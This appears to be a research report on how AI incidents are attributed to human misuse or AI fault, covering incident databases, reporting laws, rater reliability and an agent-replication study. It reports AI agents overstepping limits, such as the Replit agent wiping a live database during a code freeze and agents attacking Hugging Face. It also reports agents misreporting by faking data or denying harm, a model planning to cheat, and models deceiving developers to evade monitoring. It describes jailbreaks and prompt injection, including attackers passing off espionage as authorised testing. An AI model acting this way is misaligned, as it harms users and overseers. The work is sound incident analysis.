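Subdomain 2.2 fits best on the definitions alone. Its detailed description lists jailbreaking as a way to get unsafe output from a model. The pipeline chose subdomain 4.2, which covers people who use AI to develop weapons, but the reporters did not do that. Subdomain 7.3 matches the engineers' view that a jailbreak exploits a weakness. Its description includes hostile inputs from an attacker and missing safeguards against unintended uses.

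The definition of subdomain 7.1 is broader than its title. It covers any AI system that acts in conflict with ethical standards or with human goals, especially those of its designers or users, and it names goal misgeneralisation as one way this can happen. Anyone persuaded that jailbreaks are goal misgeneralisation could therefore put NBC's test in 7.1. Someone who read only the title probably wouldn't, because it refers to an AI "pursuing its own goals", and few people would describe a chatbot that recites a recipe for napalm that way.

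The repository has already classified jailbreaking as a general risk, but with different labels. PromptRiskDB's *Jailbreak of a model to subvert intended behavior*, an outside copy of the repository's entry, gives them as subdomain 2.2, human, intentional and post-deployment. The two classifications agree only on timing. The same scheme treats jailbreaking in general as a security problem that people cause on purpose, but an actual jailbreak as misuse that an AI caused by accident.

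### Whom the literature blames

In most of the literature, whether authors blame people or AI depends largely on the type of risk. They usually present fraud and scams (77 per cent of the risks in that subdomain) and disinformation and surveillance (68 per cent) as intentional acts by people. They usually present unfair discrimination (64 per cent) and false or misleading information (55 per cent) as unintentional acts by AI.

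"Intentional" has an unusual meaning when the entity is an AI. About half the risks in subdomain 7.1 are classified as intentional with an AI as the entity, which means there that the harm is an expected result of the AI pursuing a goal, even if no person wanted it. A risk involving a terrorist and a risk involving a system that escaped everybody's control can therefore both count as intentional.

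Some risks are not consistently attributed to either humans or AI. Half of those in the subdomain "Loss of human agency and autonomy" have neither a human nor an AI as their main cause. Overreliance on AI is blamed variously on careless users, AI systems and combinations of the two. Slattery and colleagues suggest that such risks are either more contested or more complex than others.

A person who builds a weapon with a chatbot's help is a standard example of a harm with mixed causes. Yet in subdomain 4.2, which includes weapons, 76 per cent of the risks are attributed to a human and 14 per cent to an AI, so at most 10 per cent could be attributed to both. Only 1 per cent are attributed to an AI acting unintentionally, the combination that the pipeline gave Incident 1238.

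### What a single "entity" leaves out

The scheme has an option for shared causes, but it is imprecise. In the repository paper, "other" covers both risks that arise from human-AI interaction "rather than either agent alone" and risks whose cause is ambiguous or unstated. The label alone therefore doesn't show that a person and a model both contributed.

The AI Incident Database's description of the same field mentions only causes that are ambiguous or are neither human nor AI, and omits interaction. This omission may help explain why the pipeline labeled only 8 of 988 incidents "other", while a fifth of the risks in the literature have that label.

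An early draft of the scheme had a better option, "both". Slattery and colleagues started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and divided causes into internal, external, both and unclear. Their example of "both" was an AI that people program to seek independence and that then starts improving itself. But three coders who tried the draft found "cause" too broad to apply, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. They recommended replacing "cause" with "actor" and limiting the choices to AI, human, and other or ambiguous, which removed "both".

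The label "human" also loses information, because it covers more than misuse. The examples in its definition include choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using one improperly. In the pest-control story, the label could refer to the man who lied to the chatbot or to managers who released the chatbot knowing that its refusals were weak.

These losses can affect policy. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. With its present label, NBC's test would count as evidence for technical standards, which seems sensible because OpenAI can strengthen its models' refusals. If the pipeline had chosen "human", the same test would have counted as evidence for training requirements, which probably would not stop someone who wants a nerve agent.

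The paper acknowledges that its scheme is a simplification and that many risks emerge from interactions between people and AI. This is tolerable in a literature review, which aims to map what others have written. Applying the scheme to real events is harder, because an event's causes don't depend on how a journalist presents it.

### Schemes that record something else

The AI Incident Database's other two schemes don't require annotators to choose between a person and a machine as the cause. One, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. Annotators record the system's purpose (such as recognising faces), the technology it used and the technical failure. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential", quote the passages they relied on and explain their reasoning.

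Labeling causes as "known" or "potential" suits a jailbreak rather well. NBC's story shows that the refusals failed, but not why. An annotator could label the failure "known" and a suspected reason, such as safety training that covered too few kinds of request, "potential". If OpenAI later published an explanation confirming that reason, an annotator could change its label to "known". Paeth and colleagues regard some uncertainty as unavoidable, because deciding whether an AI system caused a harm requires knowing what would have happened if it had behaved differently, which is sometimes impossible.

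GMF is hard to apply to misuse that involves no technical fault. If a fraudster makes a convincing fake video, for example, the software has worked as designed. Paeth and colleagues suggest not applying GMF to such incidents. GMF would therefore cover a poisoning carried out with a chatbot's help if the developer had trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, but perhaps not otherwise.

The other scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of someone's rights. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four elements of AI harm: (1) an entity that experienced (2) a harm event or issue that (3) can be "directly linked" to a consequence of the behaviour of (4) an AI system.

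In the poisoning case, three of the elements are easy to identify: the neighbour, the poisoning and the chatbot. The direct link is harder to establish because the man read the instructions, thought about them and then acted. Annotators who accept the link can record a tangible harm without assigning blame.

CSET's annotators also record how independently the system operated. A chatbot that gives advice a person can choose to follow or ignore has the lowest level of autonomy, and an agent that ordered the poison with nobody watching would have the highest. The level indicates how much of the harmful act the person carried out, which the MIT entity field does not capture. Annotators also record whether an event was a test and whether developers, researchers or users ran it, which would separate NBC's reporters from real attackers.

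Both schemes rely on human annotators, which limits how many incidents they cover. By 2024, the database held more than 750 incidents, and annotators had applied GMF to 188 and CSET's scheme to 214.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident does not separate human causes from model causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. In the poisoning case, the man's request is a use, the chatbot's answer is arguably a malfunction, and a decision to release the chatbot with weak safeguards would be part of its development. Any one of these is enough to make the case an incident, so classifying it as one does not identify its cause.

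Sidhu and colleagues argue that several schemes can be useful, because they can be used to answer different questions about the same event. Sidhu and colleagues are more worried about competing definitions of an incident, since a legal definition determines what companies must do.

### Recording more than one cause

A few proposals would let an investigator record several causes for one incident. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue from the AI Standards Lab, separates a harm from its *risk sources*. A risk source is anything that can give rise to a risk "alone or in combination" with other things, and it always comes before the harm in the chain of causes. The catalogue includes separate proposed taxonomies for harms and for the dimensions of risk sources.

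Under this approach, the neighbour's poisoning is the harm, and both the man's deceptive prompt and the chatbot's inadequate refusal training can be sources. Gipiškis and colleagues explicitly include human actions and inadequate safety measures among risk sources, and they accept that a source may belong to more than one category. But they wrote the catalogue mainly to help engineers spot dangers in advance, so it works best as a checklist. It offers no way to determine which sources contributed to a particular incident.

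Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, try to provide one. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from a pilot's error to the supervision and company practices behind it. For an AI agent, they propose three kinds of factor:

- *System factors* are problems that stay with the agent wherever people use it, such as flawed training data or a badly written system prompt.
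- *Contextual factors* come from the particular situation, such as an unclear instruction, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing a prompt injection.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the chain, and the other two kinds help bring them about.

Suppose a prompt injection on a web page makes an agent send a user's private data to a stranger. An investigator could record the malicious text as a contextual factor and the agent's failure to screen what it reads as a system factor. The user's company could address the first by blocking the site, and the developer could address the second by improving the screening. When a factor seems to belong to two categories, Ezell and colleagues recommend choosing whichever is more helpful for finding a remedy, or using both.

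Of these schemes, this one fits mixed-cause harms best, although it isn't designed to judge people. A malicious user's request would presumably count as a contextual factor, like a broken tool or a missing file. Anyone counting cases of misuse would still need to record the user's intent separately.

The framework also requires evidence that news stories don't contain. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of its tools. They particularly value the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In one test, an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. Public databases usually have none of this evidence, because reporting to them is voluntary and the material may be sensitive.

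MIT's update suggests an easier improvement that would work with news stories. The language model would score how relevant every label is instead of choosing one. NBC's test might then score highly for misuse, security and lack of robustness. The update's example is the risk domains, but the same method could give "human" and "AI" separate scores in the entity field, which would restore the option that the early draft had.

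### What companies have to report

Legislators face the same choice when they decide which events a company must report. The European Union's AI Act mostly avoids it by concentrating on results. As Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act, a "serious incident" is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
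- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The reporting deadline also depends on the outcome. Companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for anything else. The duty to report covers both malfunctions and "incidents", so a company might not escape it by arguing that the chatbot worked properly and the customer was to blame. But the Act doesn't define "incident", and lawyers could argue about whether the word includes deliberate abuse of a system that works as intended.

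California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, builds causes into its definition. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| What happens | Cause it points to | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Usually a person | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Left open | Some resulting harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | The model | Death or bodily injury |
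| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The model | None, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

The fourth kind excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least a billion dollars in damage.

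None of the four kinds of incident in California's law specifically covers a jailbreak. A successful attack on thousands of people with a weapon that a chatbot helped design would presumably count as a materialised catastrophic risk. Poisoning one neighbour almost certainly would not, although it might well meet the European definition if the Act's reporting duty applied to the chatbot. NBC's test would probably fall outside both laws, because nobody was hurt and the models didn't deceive OpenAI.

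California also treats near misses differently depending on their cause. A developer must report a model that deceives it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. But if someone jailbreaks a model to get a weapon recipe and is arrested before using it, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. This distinction is defensible because a model that evades monitoring may cause harm without further warning. However, official reports of near misses will include cases of model deception but leave out jailbreaks.

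The misaligned model that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights could fall under three of the four kinds, because the case involves the theft of weights, a loss of control and probably deception. Any one of these is enough. Until somebody is injured, however, only deception of the developer would count. If the model lied only to the criminal, the company could lose its weights without having a critical safety incident to report.

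## How reliable the labels are, and how a named cause can be tested

Counting incidents by cause makes sense only if another careful person reading the same reports would usually choose the same labels. Researchers check this by having two people or models label the same incidents separately. The percentage of incidents on which the two agree is a simple measure of reliability, but it can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

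Suppose Ana and Ben each label 100 incidents as "human" or "AI", and each of them chooses "human" 90 times. They agree on 90 incidents, which sounds impressive. But if they had handed out their labels at random, they would both have chosen "human" for about 81 incidents (0.9 × 0.9) and "AI" for about one, agreeing on 82 without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

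Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If Ana and Ben had each used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and agreeing on 90 incidents would have given a kappa of 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. By convention, researchers call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

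A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct. If Ana and Ben both copy the cause from the headline, they will agree perfectly even when the headline is wrong.

### Checks on the MIT tracker

The language model behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker labelled NBC's jailbreak test as misuse that an AI caused by accident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, reports that the model's labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It warns that some misclassifications probably remain and that readers should treat patterns in the data as indicative. According to the tracker's home page, MIT has not yet completed a systematic validation study.

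The early checks were informal and mostly looked at the severity of harm. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the tool's severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents.

In June 2026, MIT published a pilot study that also covered causes. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents, following the tool's instructions and using only the raw reports. Their weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large disagreements, was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. The reviewers then discussed and settled their differences, and MIT compared the labels from eight language models with the agreed ones.

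The results for the causal taxonomy look much better, with every model comfortably exceeding the agreement between the two reviewers. But MIT measured this with plain percentages, which don't correct for chance. One of the three causal fields records whether an incident happened before or after deployment, and only 2 per cent of the incidents in the tracker happened before. A model that always answered "post-deployment" for that field would probably get almost a third of all the causal labels right.

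The comparison also favoured the models, because MIT compared them with the final agreed labels but compared the reviewers with each other. If two reviewers disagreed on three incidents out of ten and settled each one by adopting one reviewer's answer, they would agree with each other 70 per cent of the time but with the final labels 85 per cent of the time on average. A model that matched the final labels 75 per cent of the time would then beat the human baseline of 70 per cent, even though the average reviewer matched those labels more often.

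Ten incidents also give only ten answers to the question of whether a human or an AI was the main cause. Some models don't reliably give the same answers when they classify the same incident again. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 was 94 per cent consistent on average across the five schemes, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 69 per cent.

### Harms are easier to label than causes

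A larger study suggests that people agree less on causes than on harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 AI incidents involving children and measured how well its coders agreed on a random sample of 150. Before the coders discussed their answers, their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on the *failure mode*, the way the system went wrong.

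People can sometimes label causes reliably. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 breakdowns in services that run AI models into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. Two raters first tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. When the team later relabelled 31 incidents, the new labels agreed with the old ones (kappa = 0.89). The written rules probably helped, but the task was also easier than classifying a jailbreak, because none of the four categories depended on what a malicious person intended.

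Another way to improve agreement is to ask a narrower question. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) classifies incidents by whether they fit a precisely worded question, rather than by cause. One such question is in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. That wording covers a failure by the model, but no one has to decide whether the model was mainly to blame.

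They tested this with one question about chatbots and another about injuries from self-driving cars. These are the average kappas for whether an incident fully matched the question:

| Question | Between two people | Between a person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model seems to agree with people better than people agree with each other, but Mengesha and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check. It used one model, one run and three or four human raters per question. One rater agreed perfectly with the model about chatbots, so the researchers suspected that the model's labels had leaked to that person. The model also agreed with people much less well on whether the harmful event in the car question had occurred. Its kappa with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people.

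Some disagreements come from the categories themselves. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, publishes a list for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into the 20 categories that OWASP was considering. The models had trouble telling apart misinformation, "weaponized" abuse, and attacks that use images, audio or video to get past safety measures. For example, a deepfake video that spreads political lies fits all three categories.

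These categories overlap because misinformation describes what a system produced, weaponised abuse describes what a person wanted, and a safety bypass describes how the safeguards failed. A mixed-cause harm can easily involve all three. Lambros and Wilson's human reviewers also found such cases hard to resolve, so a better classifier would not remove the ambiguity.

The human checks also show how unreliable the count for a single category can be. Of the incidents that the models filed under prompt injection, 93 per cent belonged there, compared with 44 per cent of those filed under safety bypasses. The lowest figure was 13 per cent, for weaknesses in the specialised databases that many AI applications search for relevant text.

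### Checking the reports and choosing a cause

Even when labellers agree perfectly, the cause they chose may not have produced the harm. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to test suspected causes by rebuilding incidents and removing the cause. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to collect reports about other AI agents, reconstruct what happened and run current models through the reconstruction.

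The initial set had 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Each was checked against the most detailed source that could be found, such as a company's own investigation. The check led to corrections in 76 records, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Two more records conflicted with their sources. According to a headline about one of them, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Two labellers who had read only the headline would probably have agreed on the wrong cause.

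ROGUE-AI's written rule for coding incidents with several causes is to choose the one closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database after receiving unclear instructions, for example, the root cause is coded as "wrong target" rather than as the instructions. The rule makes labelling more consistent, but it favours causes near the end of the causal chain, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought already got too much attention. This bias does less harm than it would in a scheme with only one field, because ROGUE-AI separately records whether anyone attacked the agent.

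Two language models from different companies labelled the incidents. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on who the attacker was, if there was one, but only 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm. That label matters most for deciding whether an incident involved misalignment, and it had the lowest agreement of the six. The two models disagreed on at least one label in 134 incidents, more than half of the total, and a third model settled most of these disagreements.

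The third model later relabelled the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, without seeing the existing labels. It agreed with those labels on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents and on the root cause in 55. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still slightly lower for the attacker (0.68) than for the root cause (0.70). Most of these incidents had no attacker, so labellers would agree on that label about 74 per cent of the time by chance, compared with about 21 per cent for the root cause, which has many possible values.

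Even with a kappa of 0.70, 17 of the 72 incidents were given a different root cause the second time. The true reliability may be lower, because the third model had helped settle the original labels and was partly being compared with itself. One of the researchers also read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and root cause every time. This is a weaker test if the researcher could see the labels, because accepting a reasonable label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

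Before testing any causes, Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted because, they reasoned, the agent had made no harmful decision. That is true by the user's standard of alignment, but not by the developer's if the developer had trained the agent to refuse. The exclusion suits a study of how agents go wrong during ordinary work or under attack from outsiders, but it also removes every agent version of the pest-control story. The replications therefore can't show how much a failure to refuse contributes to misuse.

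### The same situation with one thing removed

ROGUE-AI treats a news report as a claim that some feature of the situation, the *hazard*, made the harm more likely. It tests this claim by building two offline copies of the situation with invented data. One contains the hazard, and the other, the *matched control*, is otherwise identical. Agents then attempt the same task several times in each copy, and ordinary code checks whether any records, files or money are missing.

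The effect of the hazard on a particular model is a simple subtraction:

effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate in the matched control

If an agent caused harm in 9 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of 15 control runs, the hazard would have raised the rate of harm by 60 percentage points. The control runs are needed because an agent might cause the harm just by attempting the task, even without the hazard. Building both copies also works better than comparing the accident rates of real companies, because careless companies might both have more hazards and use worse agents, and the comparison could not separate the two causes.

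The reliability of the result depends on the quality of the copies. Before the real runs, a script that behaves recklessly must cause the harm when the hazard is present but not in the control. A model from a different company than the builder's also checks that an agent doing the task normally would encounter the hazard, and that nobody has added pressure or hints that the original report doesn't mention.

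### The deleted database

The best-known incident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt happened in July 2025, when SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When questioned, it wrote that it had panicked and run commands without permission.

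Published accounts of the incident emphasise different causes. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes an assistant that ignored explicit instructions and then invented data to cover up its error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* also focuses on the unauthorised commands. SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters, but considers the biggest issue to be that the agent's development work used the same database as the live product. It also asks "Our fault?", because nobody there had imagined that the two would share a database. A labeller could therefore blame a disobedient agent, a badly designed product or a customer who made a false assumption.

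The agent's own explanation should not count for much. In ROGUE-AI's runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them.

In the rebuilt version, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's documentation mentions that the tests and the live site share a database, and running the tests recreates one of its tables from scratch. Programmers normally run tests after a fix, but an agent that does so here wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database.

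Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The code freeze applied in both setups, so disobeying it was not enough to destroy the data. This supports SaaStr's view that the shared database was a cause.

But the results also depend on the model. GPT-5.6-luna did not wipe the records in any of its 66 sessions with the shared database, so the hazard had no measured effect for that model. When the researchers ran the same test in two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, the models asked for permission because of the freeze. The shared database was dangerous only when the agent ran the tests, so either separating the databases or using a more cautious agent would have protected the records.

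According to SaaStr, Lemkin's agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. In the replication, the agent instead does the damage by running what looks like a routine test. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary work can cause serious damage when a database is shared, but not why Lemkin's agent acted as it did.

### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of the runs that included the hazard named in the incident report, and in at most 1 per cent of the control runs. This is strong evidence that the hazards named in such reports usually contribute to the harm.

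The evidence for any single report is often weaker. The difference was statistically clear in 32 replications and suggestive in another 23, while 51 produced no harm in the main runs. The researchers later got 39 of those 51 to produce harm by using older or weaker models, or by making changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the original product. Their overall figure of 89 per cent of replications reproduced includes these 39.

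Failing to reproduce a harm doesn't refute the report of it, because reports usually leave out the conversation that led up to the harmful step. Limited public information also makes it harder to grade and interpret many of the incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

In the replications, root cause explained only 18 per cent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between individual replications explained 75 per cent. Two incidents labelled "wrong target" may therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to happen again.

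In a further experiment, the researchers looked for the causes of individual failures. They took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, went back to the moment before the harmful step, changed one element and let the same model choose again five times. They might add a warning about the hazard, repeat the user's rule, or remove the part of the task that asked for the step. An element counted as a cause if changing it at least halved the rate of harm and adding an irrelevant note of the same length did not.

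Of the 118 sessions with at least one identified cause, 62 had more than one. Counting each session once for every kind of cause present gives a total of 207, about 175 per cent of the 118 sessions.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100 per cent

A total above 100 per cent may look like an arithmetical error, but it is what we should expect when causes work together. Suppose that the chance of a certain harm depends on whether a user makes a malicious request and whether a safeguard fails, with these invented figures:

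| | Safeguard fails | Safeguard works |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 60% | 2% |
| No malicious request | 1% | 0% |

The risk of harm is 60 per cent when the request and the safeguard failure are both present. Removing only the request lowers the risk to 1 per cent, so the request seems responsible for 59/60, or about 98 per cent, of the harm. Removing only the safeguard failure lowers it to 2 per cent, so the failure seems responsible for 58/60, or about 97 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the shares add up to about 195 per cent.

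This happens because most of the harm needs both causes. The request alone accounts for 2 percentage points of the risk and the failure alone for 1. The remaining 57 points arise only when the two occur together. Removing either cause prevents all 57, so both researchers count them.

Choosing whichever cause has the larger share would not solve the problem. The request has a slightly larger share here only because a request alone is slightly more dangerous than a failure alone. If those two small risks were swapped, the label would change from "human" to "AI", even though the combination that causes nearly all the harm would be as dangerous as before.

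The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up to 100 per cent by averaging how much each cause contributes across every order in which the causes could be added. In this example, it divides the 57 shared points equally, giving 30.5 points to the request and 29.5 to the failure. The equal split comes from a decision to treat the two causes alike, not from an experiment, and that decision is itself a kind of coding rule.

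ROGUE-AI's results for prompt injection show the same pattern with real models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28 per cent of these runs but in only 1 per cent of the controls, most of which replaced the attacker's text with something harmless. The attacker's text was therefore a cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 runs with the same attacks, so DeepSeek's tendency to follow the text was also a cause.

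A matched control can still help a company decide what to fix. In the invented example, making the safeguard work prevents almost as much harm as stopping every malicious request, and a company usually has far more control over its safeguards than over its users' intentions. So the company would have good reason to fix the safeguard even if a database had recorded the incident as misuse.

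## Five disputed cases from 2025 and 2026

Courts, regulators and companies argue about whether an incident was misuse because the answer affects who pays and who has to change, even though a company can fix a safeguard without settling the question. The five cases below have much more evidence than a typical database entry, including court filings, companies' own investigations and, in one case, reasoning that the AI agents wrote down as they worked.

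### A death, and two meanings of "misuse"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework and gradually began to confide in it, and that the chatbot went on to discuss methods of suicide and help him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The family calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

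OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In the filing, which Futurism quotes, OpenAI argued that if anything could be called a cause, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that OpenAI also relied on its user agreement, which bars people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

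The filing uses "misuse" in a legal sense. A manufacturer can defend itself in a product liability case by showing that a customer used the product in a way it could not have foreseen. Someone who trims a hedge with a lawnmower misuses it in this sense without intending harm. In AI safety, a misuser intends harm, and companies respond by banning users or keeping dangerous abilities from them. Calling Adam a misuser in the AI safety sense would group him with people who intend harm, when he was the person harmed and needed protection.

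The family's word, "design", doesn't clearly describe misalignment either. If ChatGPT answered Adam as it was designed to, it was not misaligned by OpenAI's standard, and the fault lay with the company. But OpenAI's defence suggests that it had trained the model to direct people in Adam's position to help. If the model also gave the answers that the complaint describes, it acted against that training. In a blog post on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A hundred appropriate responses don't rule out a model failure, and OpenAI's acknowledgement makes one more plausible.

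If the monitoring figures are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger while the conversations continued, which suggests a separate failure by the company.

Whether a developer is liable for such a death is still unresolved. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against the company in San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines also sued. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families there did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

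### Spies with a cover story

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. The company described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but China denied this. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against a few.

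The operators chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the operators told it that it was testing a client's defences for a legitimate security firm. They also divided the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

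This case resembles the pest-control example, but with an agent instead of a chatbot. The operators' lie was plausible because security firms break into their clients' systems with permission, and the work looks much the same. Anthropic called the deception a jailbreak and treated the case as misuse. Few people would dispute that label, since the operators plainly intended harm. But by the developer's standard, the model also failed, because Claude carried out attacks that its training should have prevented.

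Whether the lie excuses Claude depends on what information it had. Each small task might have given no sign of espionage on its own, but a series of them against a government agency might have. Anthropic's report describes what Claude did, but it doesn't show whether the model internally represented the requests as harmful. Some security researchers also complained that the report gave too little technical detail for outsiders to check how much Claude did alone.

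Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret. The spies therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A model failure can thus reduce the harm from misuse instead of adding to it.

Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the operators at first, but its monitoring later detected them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned their accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

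### Grok and the open request

Most people who used Grok to make sexualised pictures did not need to give it a false reason for their requests. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and publicly posted the altered pictures, some of which showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

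Musk put the responsibility on users. On 3 January 2026 he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he added that Grok creates images only when users ask for them and refuses to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes have unexpected results.

The point about users is partly right, since users, not Grok, chose the women and often wanted to humiliate them. The suggestion of hacking is much weaker because many of the requests were plain sentences that anyone on X could read.

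Regulators looked mainly at the company. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations into X that January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one into xAI and then ordered it to stop producing such material. Replying to a user on X, Grok had meanwhile generated an admission of "lapses in safeguards", which some news outlets treated as a statement by xAI. The reply is weak evidence for the same reason as the Replit agent's explanation of why it deleted a database.

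X restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters tested Grok after these changes. In their first round, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, even when they told it that the person in the picture had not consented.

It is hard to say whether Grok was misaligned by its developer's standard, because that depends on whether xAI had trained it to refuse these requests. If xAI had, Grok's compliance was a clear alignment failure, since nobody had tricked it. If xAI had never tried to make it refuse, the model did nothing it was trained not to do, and the harm was misuse that the company had made easy. xAI's policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, which suggests that it wanted some refusals. But in 2025 it had also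 released a "spicy" setting for generating sexual material, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may not have broken its rules.

The dispute over users and safeguards therefore leaves out whether xAI meant Grok to be permissive. A company that deliberately leaves its model permissive can truthfully say that the model worked as intended, but the company then bears more of the blame. Grok was misaligned by society's standard whatever xAI intended, because it served its users at the expense of the people in the pictures.

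### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

No user asked for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

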